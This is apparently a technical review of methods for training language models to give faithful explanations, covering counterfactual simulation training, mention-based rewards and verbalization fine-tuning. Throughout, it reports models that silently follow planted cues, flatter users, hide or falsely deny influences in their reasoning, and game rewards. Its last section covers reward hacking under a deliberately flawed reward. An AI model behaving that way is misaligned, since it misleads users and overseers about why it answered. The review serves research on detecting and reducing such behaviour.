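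When none of the model's responses is faithful, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning. The copy receives the prompts with and without the cue, along with the model's answer and reasoning for each. If the cue changed the answer, the copy must begin with the argument the model gave without the cue, then say that the cue is the reason for switching. If the cue didn't change the answer, the copy must say that it had no influence. The copy gets ten attempts to write reasoning from which the simulator predicts correctly.

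Training then uses the faithful response $(c^+, a^+)$ and, where there is one, the unfaithful response $(c^-, a^-)$:

$$L = -R \log \pi_\theta(c^+, a^+ \mid p) \;-\; \lambda R \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(c^-, a^- \mid p) + \epsilon\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss for the faithful response. The second is an unlikelihood loss, which falls as the unfaithful response becomes less probable. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.4, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. $R$ weights each example, and Hase and Potts set it to 5 for reasoning that is actively helpful or harmful.

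The unlikelihood term may do very little. A whole response of more than a hundred words has a tiny probability, so one minus that probability is almost exactly 1 and its logarithm is almost 0. The term can hardly affect training unless the program applies it token by token. In early experiments, Hase and Potts saw little difference between $\lambda$ values of 0.1, 0.4 and 1, which is consistent with the term having little effect. The full loss did better than plain fine-tuning on faithful responses, but plain fine-tuning also left out the weights $R$, so the weights may explain the difference.

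Weighting the training examples can also change the behavior that the explanations are meant to describe. Reasoning usually helps the simulator only when a cue changed the answer, because the simulator seldom guesses this without being told. Giving those examples more weight trains the model to follow cues as well as disclose them. Hase and Potts report that a weight of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant for large models, while higher weights could increase it and lower ones could reduce it. They also train on questions without cues, paired with the model's own answers, to keep those answers stable.

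One of their examples shows what the training produces. A woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut after her husband had said he was saving it for the morning, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Without that opinion, gpt-oss-120b answers yes. With it, the untrained model answers no, on the grounds that taking a donut is a minor matter. After training, the model argues that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes, then writes that it will adjust its answer to match the user's view, and answers no. (Hase and Potts write that the original reasoning doesn't mention the user's opinion. The text they print does mention it, but doesn't present it as a reason.)

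The trained model is as sycophantic as before. By design, CST rewards a model only for reasoning that makes its behavior predictable, regardless of which evidence the model follows.

### How much CST improves

As in Anwar and colleagues' experiments, a monitor could score well on accuracy without detecting anything. Hase and Potts therefore use the G-mean, the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})}.$$

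Recall is the share of influenced answers that the monitor detects, and the false positive rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. A monitor that always predicts "no influence" has a recall of 0, so its G-mean is also 0.

On SNLI, training raised recall from 12% to 87% while the false positive rate stayed below 3%. At a false positive rate of 3%, the G-mean would rise from $\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.97} = 34\%$ to $\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.97} = 92\%$, a gain of 58 points. The largest G-mean gain that Hase and Potts report for their four main datasets is 48 points, so the recall figures and the reported G-mean gains probably come from different runs.

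Those four datasets are SNLI, two sets of ethical questions and one set of law questions. The gains for gpt-oss-120b ranged from 31 to 48 points. The monitor that wasn't given the reasoning barely improved, so the gains came from the reasoning and not from more predictable answers. Accuracy on the questions themselves usually changed by at most one or two points.

The results on generic counterfactuals were much weaker. Simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points, and only part of that came from better reasoning. The simulator's advantage from seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about whether a claim is justified. On everyday moral questions and law questions, the simulator improved about as much without the reasoning, so training made the answers more consistent without making the explanations more informative. On MMLU's general knowledge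 questions, accuracy fell slightly.

Another experiment suggests a reason for the gap. Hase and Potts put the cue in the changed question but not in the original, so the trained model had to guess which cue to write about and describe in advance how it would affect its answer. If the explanation discussed a comment marking the correct answer, but the changed question contained a professor's opinion, the explanation was useless to the simulator. When the cue is in the original question, the relevant factor is already in the model's input when it writes the explanation. A generic counterfactual can change almost anything, and no explanation of reasonable length can cover every possible change.

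Rewriting accounts for much of CST's efficiency. Hase and Potts compared it on MMLU with pure reinforcement learning, which sampled eight responses per question without rewriting any. With rewriting, the G-mean reached 78% after two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach that level. On held-out cues, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning leveled off at around 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 to 187 words, compared with 133 words after rewriting. Hase and Potts gave reinforcement learning the simulator that suited it best, so the comparison probably understates rewriting's advantage. Rewriting is less dependable on generic counterfactuals because they have no single cue to disclose, and it succeeds there for at most 70% to 80% of the unfaithful responses.

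Prompting helped less than training. The best prompt, which described exactly how the simulation test works, raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean by about 11 points, compared with about 36 for training. Prompts that asked for an exhaustive account of the reasoning or quoted Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness worked less well. Increasing the amount of reasoning made almost no difference for gpt-oss-120b. CST also outperformed verbalization fine-tuning, a related method for getting models to report the influence of cues, by 27 points to 5.

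Further tests show how far the training carries over:

| Test | Model | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cues, general knowledge | Qwen3-4B | 35% | 61% |
| Held-out cues, general knowledge | Qwen3-235B | 35% | 70% |
| New dataset, science | gpt-oss-20b | 55% | 90% |
| New dataset, everyday moral questions | gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 64% |
| New dataset, medical exams | gpt-oss-20b | 25% | 72% |
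| Cues for an answer | Qwen3-235B | 34% | 72% |
| Cues against an answer | Qwen3-235B | 53% | 57% |

The larger Qwen model scored no higher than the smaller one before training but improved more with it. Size alone does not explain the results, since a 30-billion-parameter model did about as well as the largest.

The last row covers cues that argue against an option, for instance with a comment marking it as incorrect. These cues changed 18% of Qwen3-235B's answers, compared with 22% for cues that argue for an option. Hase and Potts trained the model on these same cues and tested it on new questions, which should have been an easy test. The model fitted its training examples perfectly but hardly improved on new ones. It had learned to acknowledge the cue's influence correctly on each training question, but not to recognize when a new answer called for that acknowledgment. Hase and Potts suspect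 that language models handle negation badly.

### Explaining a pattern of behavior

A simulator can also score a general description of a model's behavior, which a reader could apply to many inputs. *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (Malladi and Srivastava, ICML 2026) trains a separate 8-billion-parameter explainer, OPeX, to write such descriptions. OPeX learns through GRPO with two rewards. *Recoverability* measures whether an explanation recovers the explained model's predictions on examples already seen, and *simulatability* measures whether it predicts the model's behavior on new inputs.

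OPeX scored about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability, ahead of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and explanations written by people. In a user study, its explanations improved people's classification accuracy by 15% over strong baselines. Simulatability is the more informative score, because an explanation could score well on recoverability by describing the known examples one by one.

When the explainer is a separate model, the explained model stays fixed, so training can't raise the score by changing its behavior. But the explainer has access only to the model's inputs and outputs, so it can't tell which features the model uses when those features always change together, such as income and postcode in the lending example. OPeX also doesn't make a model better at explaining itself.

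*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) has the model describe its own behavior and implements the consistency function $\phi$ proposed in *Position*. For each class of requests, the model writes several candidate descriptions. The method scores each description by how well it fits a response the model gave separately, and a GRPO-style update favors the higher-scoring ones. The same procedure can instead hold the description fixed and train the responses to fit it.

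In their first experiment, which needs no judge, they fine-tuned a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads, and then asked it to state those probabilities. The reward is the log-likelihood of the model's own flips under the stated probability. If the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 0.7 gives a reward of −61.1 and stating 0.5 gives −69.3. On coins held out from this training, the fit between stated and actual frequencies ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model trained directly on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. This is good evidence that a model can learn to report a regularity in its own outputs without being given the right explanation, though the explanation here is only a single number.

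The second experiment asks Llama 3.1 8B for rules about when it refuses requests, such as requests for discriminatory text. Pres and colleagues tested the rules on 400 new requests close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the simulator. The table also shows how often harmful requests succeeded on a standard safety test:

| What training updates | NSG | Successful harmful requests |
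|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 15% |
| Descriptions | 0.81 | Somewhat lower |
| Behavior | −0.29 | 0.5% |
| Both | 0.66 | 3.5% |

Training the behavior made the model safer but left its rules vague. NSG may exaggerate how bad those rules are, because it divides the change in a simulator's accuracy by the simulator's error rate without the rule. If a simulator predicts 90% of responses without a rule and 87% with one, the NSG is −0.3.

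In early runs, models often came to report that they follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, which fits almost any response. Pres and colleagues countered this by asking for specific conditions and by using a jury of models with opposing ethical outlooks, which should disagree about what a vague rule implies. The training requests also have to elicit both refusals and compliance, because otherwise the rules have no boundary to describe. This was a problem with Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly everything.

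### What a simulator can miss

In CST's cue setting, the reasoning only has to reveal whether the cue changed the answer. When there are two options, "I will defer to the professor" is enough for the simulator to identify the other answer. The rest of the reasoning can be wrong without lowering the reward. In one example, Qwen3-235B's reasoning gives a long argument that a man who set fire to a restaurant's waste paper is guilty of arson for one reason, then switches to another reason because the biologist Robert Sapolsky supposedly prefers it. The simulator can ignore the legal argument because the text also states that the model would otherwise have chosen the first option.

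The rewritten training examples don't record how the model reached its answer either. When a cue changed the answer, they combine a statement that the cue influenced the answer with an argument from a run without the cue. Training may lead the model to work the way it describes, since it now writes that statement before it answers. In that case, the computation would have changed to fit the text, and a high G-mean could result from this change as well as from better reporting.

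A model might also use a pattern in the data to learn when to say that a cue changed its answer. Hase and Potts pointed 80% of their cues at the wrong option. If a capable model agrees with a cue that it can tell is wrong, the cue probably changed its answer, and an outsider could infer this too. The low false positive rate shows that the model doesn't report an influence every time it sees a cue, but not that it has special insight into its own processing. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) pointed its cues at random options, including the correct one, but a wrong answer is still some evidence that the cue had an influence.

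Biases that the simulator shares with the model are harder to detect. Suppose the simulator shares the bias of the hiring model in the earlier example and predicts lower ratings for applicants with employment gaps. Its predictions are correct whether or not the explanation mentions the gaps, so the reward does not favor explanations that mention them. CST's filter for generic questions makes this problem worse because it discards the questions on which the simulator and the model agree.

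*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) found signs of such overlap. Simulators predicted the outputs of text classifiers on test cases chosen so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. Given only the task description and class names, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifiers' errors. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. To prevent simulators from solving the task themselves, the researchers also replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0". The most helpful explanation in that setting only revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon", which is another case of leakage.

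This problem affects CST less than the classifier experiments, because CST compares predictions with and without the reasoning. Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers also use several simulators, include more of the model's errors and add a baseline that only leaks. A human reader would be another useful check. Hase and colleagues found that people were better at predicting people's answers and models were better at predicting models' answers, by about 13 points on average. Reasoning that helps a language model make predictions may therefore help a person less.

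The choice of counterfactuals also limits what the model learns. Hase and Potts found no transfer between training on cues and training on generic questions. A model trained to admit following a professor's opinion may still give a poor account of why it rejected a loan application. Developers can't write a cue for every factor that might matter.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore search for the relevant changes automatically. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behavior in responses to real user prompts, so researchers don't have to plant a cue. An AI agent then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were renamed `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only one of 30. An explanation that attributes the mistake to the parameter names predicts this result.

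They used the investigations to train models in two ways. The first was to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behavior. These models improved on new prompts and on cue tests absent from training. The second, training models to write open-ended explanations, was less successful. On the cue tests, Qwen3.5-397B correctly attributed its answer to the cue more often (68%, up from 59%), but Qwen3-8B didn't improve. On other behavior, the trained explanations helped weak simulators and misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A developer who used only a weak simulator to compute the reward would have counted this training as a success.

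## Rewarding explanations that name what changed the answer

During training, developers can also check explanations on changed inputs without a simulator. They insert something into the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the insertion. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turn this test into a reward in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In their example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the developer inserts "secretly" before "stayed late", the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy.

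### Influence, mention and Phi-CCT

The test records two facts about each insertion. *Influence* $I$ is 1 if the insertion changes the model's answer and 0 if it doesn't. *Mention* $M$ is 1 if the explanation of the new answer includes the inserted word or refers to the inserted opinion, and 0 otherwise.

Atanasova and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested only influential insertions, counting how often the explanation left them out. A model can get a perfect score on that test by repeating the whole prompt as its explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, found a milder form of this problem in Llama 2 70B. Its explanations left out 24% of influential words on a set of commonsense questions and 29% on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations written by people. The commonsense explanations looked more faithful by this measure, but they mentioned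 most inserted words whether or not those words influenced the answer.

Siegel and colleagues proposed measuring the correlation between mention and the size of the shift in the model's answer probabilities. By this measure, the commonsense explanations scored only 0.08 and the e-SNLI explanations 0.41. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) simplified the measure so that it needs only the model's text. The simplified measure, Phi-CCT (the phi version of the Correlational Counterfactual Test), is the correlation between $I$ and $M$. Across experiments with 75 models, it accounted for 92% of the variance in the original measure.

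Suppose a researcher tests 100 insertions and gets these counts:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not influential | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

With $n_{IM}$ for the number of cases with a given influence and mention, the formula is

$$\text{Phi-CCT} = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}} = \frac{30 \times 40 - 20 \times 10}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 40 \times 60}} \approx 0.41.$$

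The score is 1 if the explanations mention exactly the insertions that mattered, and 0 if mention is unrelated to influence.

### Why the training data has to be balanced

A correlation needs many examples, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response. Cheah and colleagues therefore give a reward of 1 if influence and mention agree and 0 if they don't:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[M = I].$$

The explanations in the table would earn an average reward of 0.7.

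This reward fails when few insertions change the answer. If only 5% do, a model that never mentions insertions earns 95% of the possible reward. A model that mentions 60% of influential insertions and 20% of the others, as in the table, would earn only 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.8, or 79%. Training would push this model to stop mentioning insertions, although its explanations are more informative than the first model's.

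Real insertions can change the answer even less often. When Siegel and colleagues inserted random words into ComVE, a dataset about which of two sentences violates common sense, only 1.4% of the insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer.

To prevent this, Cheah and colleagues keep sampling insertions until they have enough influential and non-influential cases, then discard the surplus so that each makes up half of the data. Always mentioning the insertion or never mentioning it then earns 50% of the reward.

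Balancing the data makes the reward usable, but it also makes the test unlike ordinary use. If only 5% of insertions were influential and the mention rates stayed the same, the Phi-CCT score in the example would fall from 0.41 to 0.21. Out of 1,000 insertions, the model would mention 30 that changed the answer and 190 that didn't, so only 14% of the insertions it mentioned would be influential. A good score on balanced data therefore doesn't show how far a reader can trust a mention in ordinary use.

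### Training on agreement

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on questions from e-SNLI and Social IQa, which asks about everyday social situations. They held out ComVE and StrategyQA to see whether the training carries over to other datasets. They used two kinds of insertion:

- Random words are adjectives and adverbs that a program places where the grammar allows them. A language model then picks the most natural-sounding version.
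- Opinions are sentences such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The suggested answer is always wrong.

An insertion can change one model's answer but not another's, so each model needs its own dataset. To build it, the researchers run the model on every question with and without the insertion and record whether the answer changed.

During training, the model receives the question with the insertion, along with its own answer, then writes 16 post-hoc explanations. A program searches each explanation for the inserted word or the person whose opinion the prompt cites, and computes its reward. GRPO then compares the 16 rewards and updates the model using only the explanation tokens.

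Training reinforces explanations that mention an inserted opinion if the opinion changed the answer, and discourages them if it didn't. But if none of the 16 explanations mentions an opinion that mattered, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This probably makes some influences much harder to train on than others. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* measured how often at least one of several sampled chains of thought acknowledged a cue that had changed the answer. With 16 samples and a professor's opinion as the cue, the figure was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for two Llama models. Additional samples hardly raised the figure when the cue was in metadata or marked with black squares.

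Cheah and colleagues also checked whether the model gamed the reward by writing very short explanations to avoid mentioning anything by accident, or by copying long stretches of the prompt so that the search finds a match. The explanations did get shorter, mainly where the model mentioned no insertion. But among correct disclosures, the share of words that also appeared in the prompt did not rise significantly, so the gains don't seem to come from copying.

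### Predicting an influence and disclosing it

Before using reinforcement learning, Cheah and colleagues tested whether the models could learn to recognize what influenced their answers. They fine-tuned each model to answer yes or no when asked whether a given insertion had changed its answer. The correlation between predicted and true influence rose from near zero to above 0.66.

That figure is for Llama, but it is unclear which experiment it belongs to. The results table gives 0.667 for Llama when it was trained on opinions and tested on random words, but only 0.114 when it was both trained and tested on random words. Someone probably swapped the two labels. For Qwen, whose results are easier to interpret, the correlation on test questions from the training datasets rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions. On the held-out datasets, it reached only about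 0.12 for random words, which was no better than before training, and 0.13 for opinions.

The fine-tuned models did not use this ability when they explained their answers. They often wrote generic explanations, for instance that the word had not affected the decision. A yes-or-no question names the factor to consider, but to explain an answer, the model has to find that factor in the whole prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also had more success with yes-or-no questions than with open-ended explanations.

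Reinforcement learning did change the explanations. These are the Phi-CCT scores:

| Model | Insertion tested | Questions | Untrained | Trained on random words | Trained on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random words | Familiar datasets | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.178 |
| | | Held-out datasets | −0.073 | 0.070 | 0.108 |
| | Opinions | Familiar datasets | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.664 |
| | | Held-out datasets | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.246 |
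| Qwen3-8B | Random words | Familiar datasets | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.208 |
| | | Held-out datasets | 0.069 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| | Opinions | Familiar datasets | 0.058 | 0.069 | 0.607 |
| | | Held-out datasets | 0.048 | 0.138 | 0.691 |

Training on opinions worked well on new questions from familiar datasets, where the score rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. On held-out datasets, Qwen scored 0.691, the figure emphasized in the abstract. This is the best result in the study but not a typical one, and Llama reached only 0.246 on the same test. Training on random words produced scores of only 0.070 and 0.093 on held-out datasets, so there is little sign that either model learned to recognize influential words in general.

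Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak and went in one direction. Cheah and colleagues write that Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words. They suggest that it may have learned an abstract rule connecting influence to disclosure, because random words have no fixed wording to memorize. But in their results table, 0.178 is the score for the reverse case, training on opinions and testing on random words. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.057 on opinions, compared with 0.038 before training. The small transfer therefore doesn't support their argument. Qwen showed no transfer from opinions to random words on the familiar datasets.

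As in Counterfactual Simulation Training, the high scores on opinions may come partly from a pattern in the data. The suggested answer is always wrong, so a model could do well by mentioning the colleague whenever it agrees with them. This rule fails when the model would have chosen the same wrong option anyway, as in one printed example where Qwen chooses B with or without the remark that the user's family thinks the answer is B. No comparable rule exists for random words, which would explain why training on them carried over poorly to other datasets. Testing the rule as a baseline would show how much of the 0.664 it can account for.

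The influence labels also come from the model before training. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may go out of date as the model changes, and that part of the gain could come from the model's answers drifting toward the old labels. They did not measure this drift. They suggest measuring influence again at every training step, which would keep the labels up to date but require more computation. They also write in one place that the final evaluation uses the trained model's answers and in another that it uses the original ones. If it uses the original answers, the scores show how well the explanations fit the model before training.

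### Imitating explanations that are probably faithful

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, remove words instead of inserting them, and use supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. They first find the word that matters most to the model's answer $a$. If $p_{-w}$ is the prompt with word $w$ blanked out, the importance of that word is

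$$\pi_\theta(a \mid p) - \pi_\theta(a \mid p_{-w}).$$

If the model gives "negative" a probability of 95% for "I hate waking up early" and 40% once "hate" is blanked out, the importance of "hate" is 55 percentage points.

Doi and colleagues use the most important word in a sentence to build target explanations in three styles. In the attribution style, the model names the word ("hate"). In the redaction style, it rewrites the sentence with that word blanked out. In the counterfactual style, it replaces the word with one that should change the answer, as in "I love waking up early". The researchers call these targets "pseudo-faithful" because nobody knows the truly faithful explanation, and the targets are only more likely to pass a test than the model's own explanations. An explanation passes if the model's answer changes when the researchers edit the input as the explanation indicates.

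They trained Tulu-2, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The training mixed 50,000 of these explanations with 10,000 ordinary instruction examples so that the model would keep its other abilities. The table shows the share of explanations from the 13-billion-parameter model that passed before and after training:

| Style | Sentiment of posts | SNLI | Topic of news headlines |
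|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redaction | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both model sizes, the score rose in 15 of 18 combinations of style and task. Training on correct classifications without explanations brought little improvement and often lowered the score, so the gains came from the explanations.

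The attribution and redaction scores look low mostly because of the test. The sentiment task has only two classes, so if blanking out the most important word doesn't change the answer, blanking out any other single word won't either. The constructed targets passed 34.2% of the time for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger one, which are approximately the highest possible scores. After training, attribution reached 30.0% and 25.5%, so the models learned most of what the method could teach them about naming a single word. No single word determined the answer for about two thirds of the posts, so a one-word explanation can't be complete for those posts.

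Some of the comparisons are less reliable than they appear, because Doi and colleagues exclude explanations that break the format rules. On the sentiment task, only 1,072 of the larger model's roughly 5,000 counterfactual explanations were valid before training, compared with 4,516 afterward. The scores of 30.3% before and 59.5% after were therefore measured on different sets of posts. The attribution results don't have this problem, since more than 4,200 explanations were valid on each task both before and after training.

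Attribution also transferred best to other tasks. A model trained to name important words in the sentiment task improved by 7.2 percentage points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news topics, while the other two styles transferred poorly. When the prompts allowed explanations of any length, the larger model's attribution score on the sentiment task rose from 23.4% to 43.5%, although it had trained only on single words.

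Doi and colleagues also report consistent transfer between styles. For example, a model that learned to name important words in posts became better at blanking them out or replacing them. Several of these results rest on very few explanations, which weakens them as evidence that training teaches more than a format. After attribution training on news topics, the larger model produced one valid redaction in about 5,000 attempts. There were fewer than 50 valid explanations in four of the 18 combinations of task, training style and test style. In the better-supported cases, the model still had to apply what it had learned in a different form, which Cheah and colleagues did not test.

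### A mention can misdescribe the influence

Verbalization means explicitly stating that a factor influenced the answer. Rewarding a mention sets a much weaker requirement, as examples in Cheah and colleagues' paper show. In one, a cyclist in a helmet and black jacket is riding down the road, and Qwen is asked whether we can infer that he is fixing his bike. It answers no. When the prompt adds that a colleague chose C, "maybe", Qwen also chooses "maybe". After Qwen is trained on opinions, its explanation argues that the description contains no information about repairs, then ends, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." The explanation mentions the colleague's answer but doesn't say that it influenced Qwen's.

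This explanation earns the full reward because the colleague's opinion changed the answer and the explanation mentions the colleague. But it presents the opinion as something the model checked and found to be right, when the model would have answered differently without it. The colleague's name is a useful warning to readers who notice it, but the explanation misleads anyone who takes it at face value.

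A model would also earn the reward for falsely denying that the opinion changed its answer. If it writes "My colleague's view played no part in this", the search finds the word "colleague" and counts a mention. The same sentence earns nothing when it is true. Siegel and colleagues warn about this kind of "negative mention" and tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors. Counterfactual Simulation Training would penalize the false denial because it would lead the simulator to a wrong prediction.

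Word matching can also miss a relevant explanation or credit an irrelevant one. For the sentence "There are several educated people", the inserted word "educated" changed Qwen's answer. The untrained model earned the reward by explaining that the scene gives no basis for inferring "educated" people. After training on random words, the model gave the same reason but earned no reward because it wrote "education level" instead. In a question about whether the poet Rumi's "early work" appeared in a magazine, Qwen argued that magazines didn't exist in the 13th century, and it earned the reward only because it repeated the phrase "early work". That argument applies equally to Rumi's later work, so it doesn't explain why adding "early" changed the answer.

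The test can also miss a real influence. Suppose a teacher and a friend both suggest C, and either opinion alone would make the model choose it. Adding the second opinion to a prompt that contains the first doesn't change the answer, so the test labels the second opinion non-influential and the reward discourages mentioning it. Siegel and colleagues note that single-word insertions have this weakness whenever the prompt already contains another sufficient reason.

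An explanation could instead state how much each factor mattered. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to give particular weights to the attributes of the options it chose between, then asked it to report those weights. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights that guided its decisions, and training on accurate reports raised the correlation. In the cyclist example, such a report would have to state how much the colleague's view counted, which "the colleague's answer is correct" leaves out. But this approach requires a task in which researchers can estimate the true weights from many decisions.

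Developers could also keep an ordinary reward model and give it the result of the input test. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tried this with algebra problems whose prompts included the solution and an instruction not to use it. They tested whether the model relied on the solution by replacing it with one to an unrelated problem. When they used a standard reward model, without this comparison, to pick the best of 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, but the share of responses that acknowledged using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

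Giving the reward model information about whether the solution had affected the answer reduced misleading explanations in experiments. Unlike a word search, a reward model evaluates the whole explanation, so it could in principle distinguish "I followed my colleague" from "my colleague is right". But it might still score the more convincing one higher.

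## Tests in which the reward favors a shortcut

Cheah and colleagues, like Hase and Potts, tested their models as soon as the training for better explanations ended. A developer would usually go on training such a model for other purposes, and the later rewards may have flaws that nobody has noticed. An outcome reward is the same whether or not the model discloses an exploit, such as the lookup tables in Jia and colleagues' code-repair experiment, so the model may stop disclosing as it learns to exploit the flaw. A harder test is therefore to train a model for disclosure, then reward it for using a shortcut, and check whether it still mentions the shortcut.

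### A reward for following cues

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They used seven cues, each of which always points to a wrong answer:

| Cue | What the prompt contains | Used to train disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Black square | A square next to the correct answer in each worked example and next to a wrong answer in the question | Yes |
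| Post hoc | A wrong answer that the researchers forced the model to give before it reasons | Yes |
| Stanford professor | A professor's opinion | No |
| Wrong example | The same question among the worked examples, with a wrong answer | No |
| Metadata | An answer field in the question's metadata | No |
| Validation function | Python code that checks for a particular answer | No |
| Unauthorized access | A system message saying that the model has gained access to the answer | No |

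In the reinforcement learning stage, 90% of the 4,210 questions contain a cue. The reward for an answer $a$ is

$$R = \begin{cases} \mathbb{1}[a = a_{\text{cued}}] & \text{if the prompt contains a cue,} \\ \mathbb{1}[a = a_{\text{correct}}] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A model can earn the full reward only by following the cues. Flaws in real rewards are rarely this consistent, but raters who tend to favor answers that agree with them create a similar incentive.

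To measure a cue's influence, Turpin and colleagues point it at two different answers and count the model as influenced if its answer follows the cue both times. The *verbalization rate* is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning gives the cue as a reason, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge doesn't count reasoning that works out the answer independently and then notes that the cue points to the same answer, so it probably wouldn't count the explanation in Cheah and colleagues' cyclist example that ended by calling the colleague's answer correct.

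Their main metric is the effective cue influence rate (ECR), the share of all responses that follow a cue without disclosing it:

$$\text{ECR} = (1 - \text{verbalization rate}) \times \text{cue influence rate}.$$

If a model follows cues in 99% of its responses and discloses this in 11% of those cases, the ECR is 0.99 × 0.89, or 88%. A method can lower the ECR by making the model follow cues less often or disclose them more often.

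### Ignoring cues or disclosing them

The older approach is to make the model ignore cues. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, have a model answer a question without a cue, then fine-tune it to give the same response $y$ when the prompt contains one:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid p_{\text{cued}}), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid p).$$

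Here $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the model before training. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) needs no correct answers, because the model's own uncued response is the target.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on prompts in which the user suggests an answer. On new tasks, these suggestions increased how often the model gave the suggested wrong answer by 23 percentage points before training and by 3 points afterward. Across eight other kinds of bias, the average effect fell from 43% to 27%. Training helped least when the prompt contained an argument for the wrong answer (67% to 59%) or when the bias came from the order of two options (51% to 49%).

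BCT makes explanations more accurate indirectly, by making the model follow fewer cues. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 biased responses and found that the models almost never mentioned the bias, so a model that gives fewer biased responses also gives fewer misleading explanations. Pres and colleagues call this self-alignment. BCT also works on larger models. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it made Gemini 2.5 Flash agree less often with users' wrong answers without lowering its accuracy on MMLU.

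Verbalization fine-tuning (VFT), the method that Turpin and colleagues propose, trains the model to disclose cues. They first run the model on each question with and without a cue, then build the training data from the results:

- If the cue changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't disclose it, Claude Sonnet 4 edits the reasoning that the model wrote *without* the cue. It makes as few changes as possible while making the text reach the cued answer and name the cue as the reason. The researchers start from the uncued reasoning because the cue has often distorted the other version.
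- If the cue changed the answer and the reasoning discloses it, the response stays as it is. Llama almost never produced such responses.
- If the cue did not change the answer, the model trains on its uncued reasoning, as in BCT.

One question is whether a court would strike down a state law against buying from companies that do business with Cuba. Without a cue, the model reasoned that the law interferes with federal foreign policy and chose C. The researchers then forced it to answer B first. The edited reasoning has the same summary of the facts, followed by a statement that the earlier answer is influencing the analysis and the conclusion that the law is constitutional, which is B. As in Counterfactual Simulation Training, the edited reasoning doesn't record how the model reached its answer.

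The training data has 3,352 examples, of which 10% contain no cue. Turpin and colleagues compared VFT with BCT and with no preparation, then trained all three models on the flawed reward. The figures for cues are averages over the five that VFT and BCT did not use, and the accuracy is for questions without a cue:

| Preparation | Reinforcement learning | Cue influence | Verbalization | ECR | Accuracy |
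|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before | 10% | 8% | 9% | 73% |
| | After | Over 99% | 11% | 88% | 65% |
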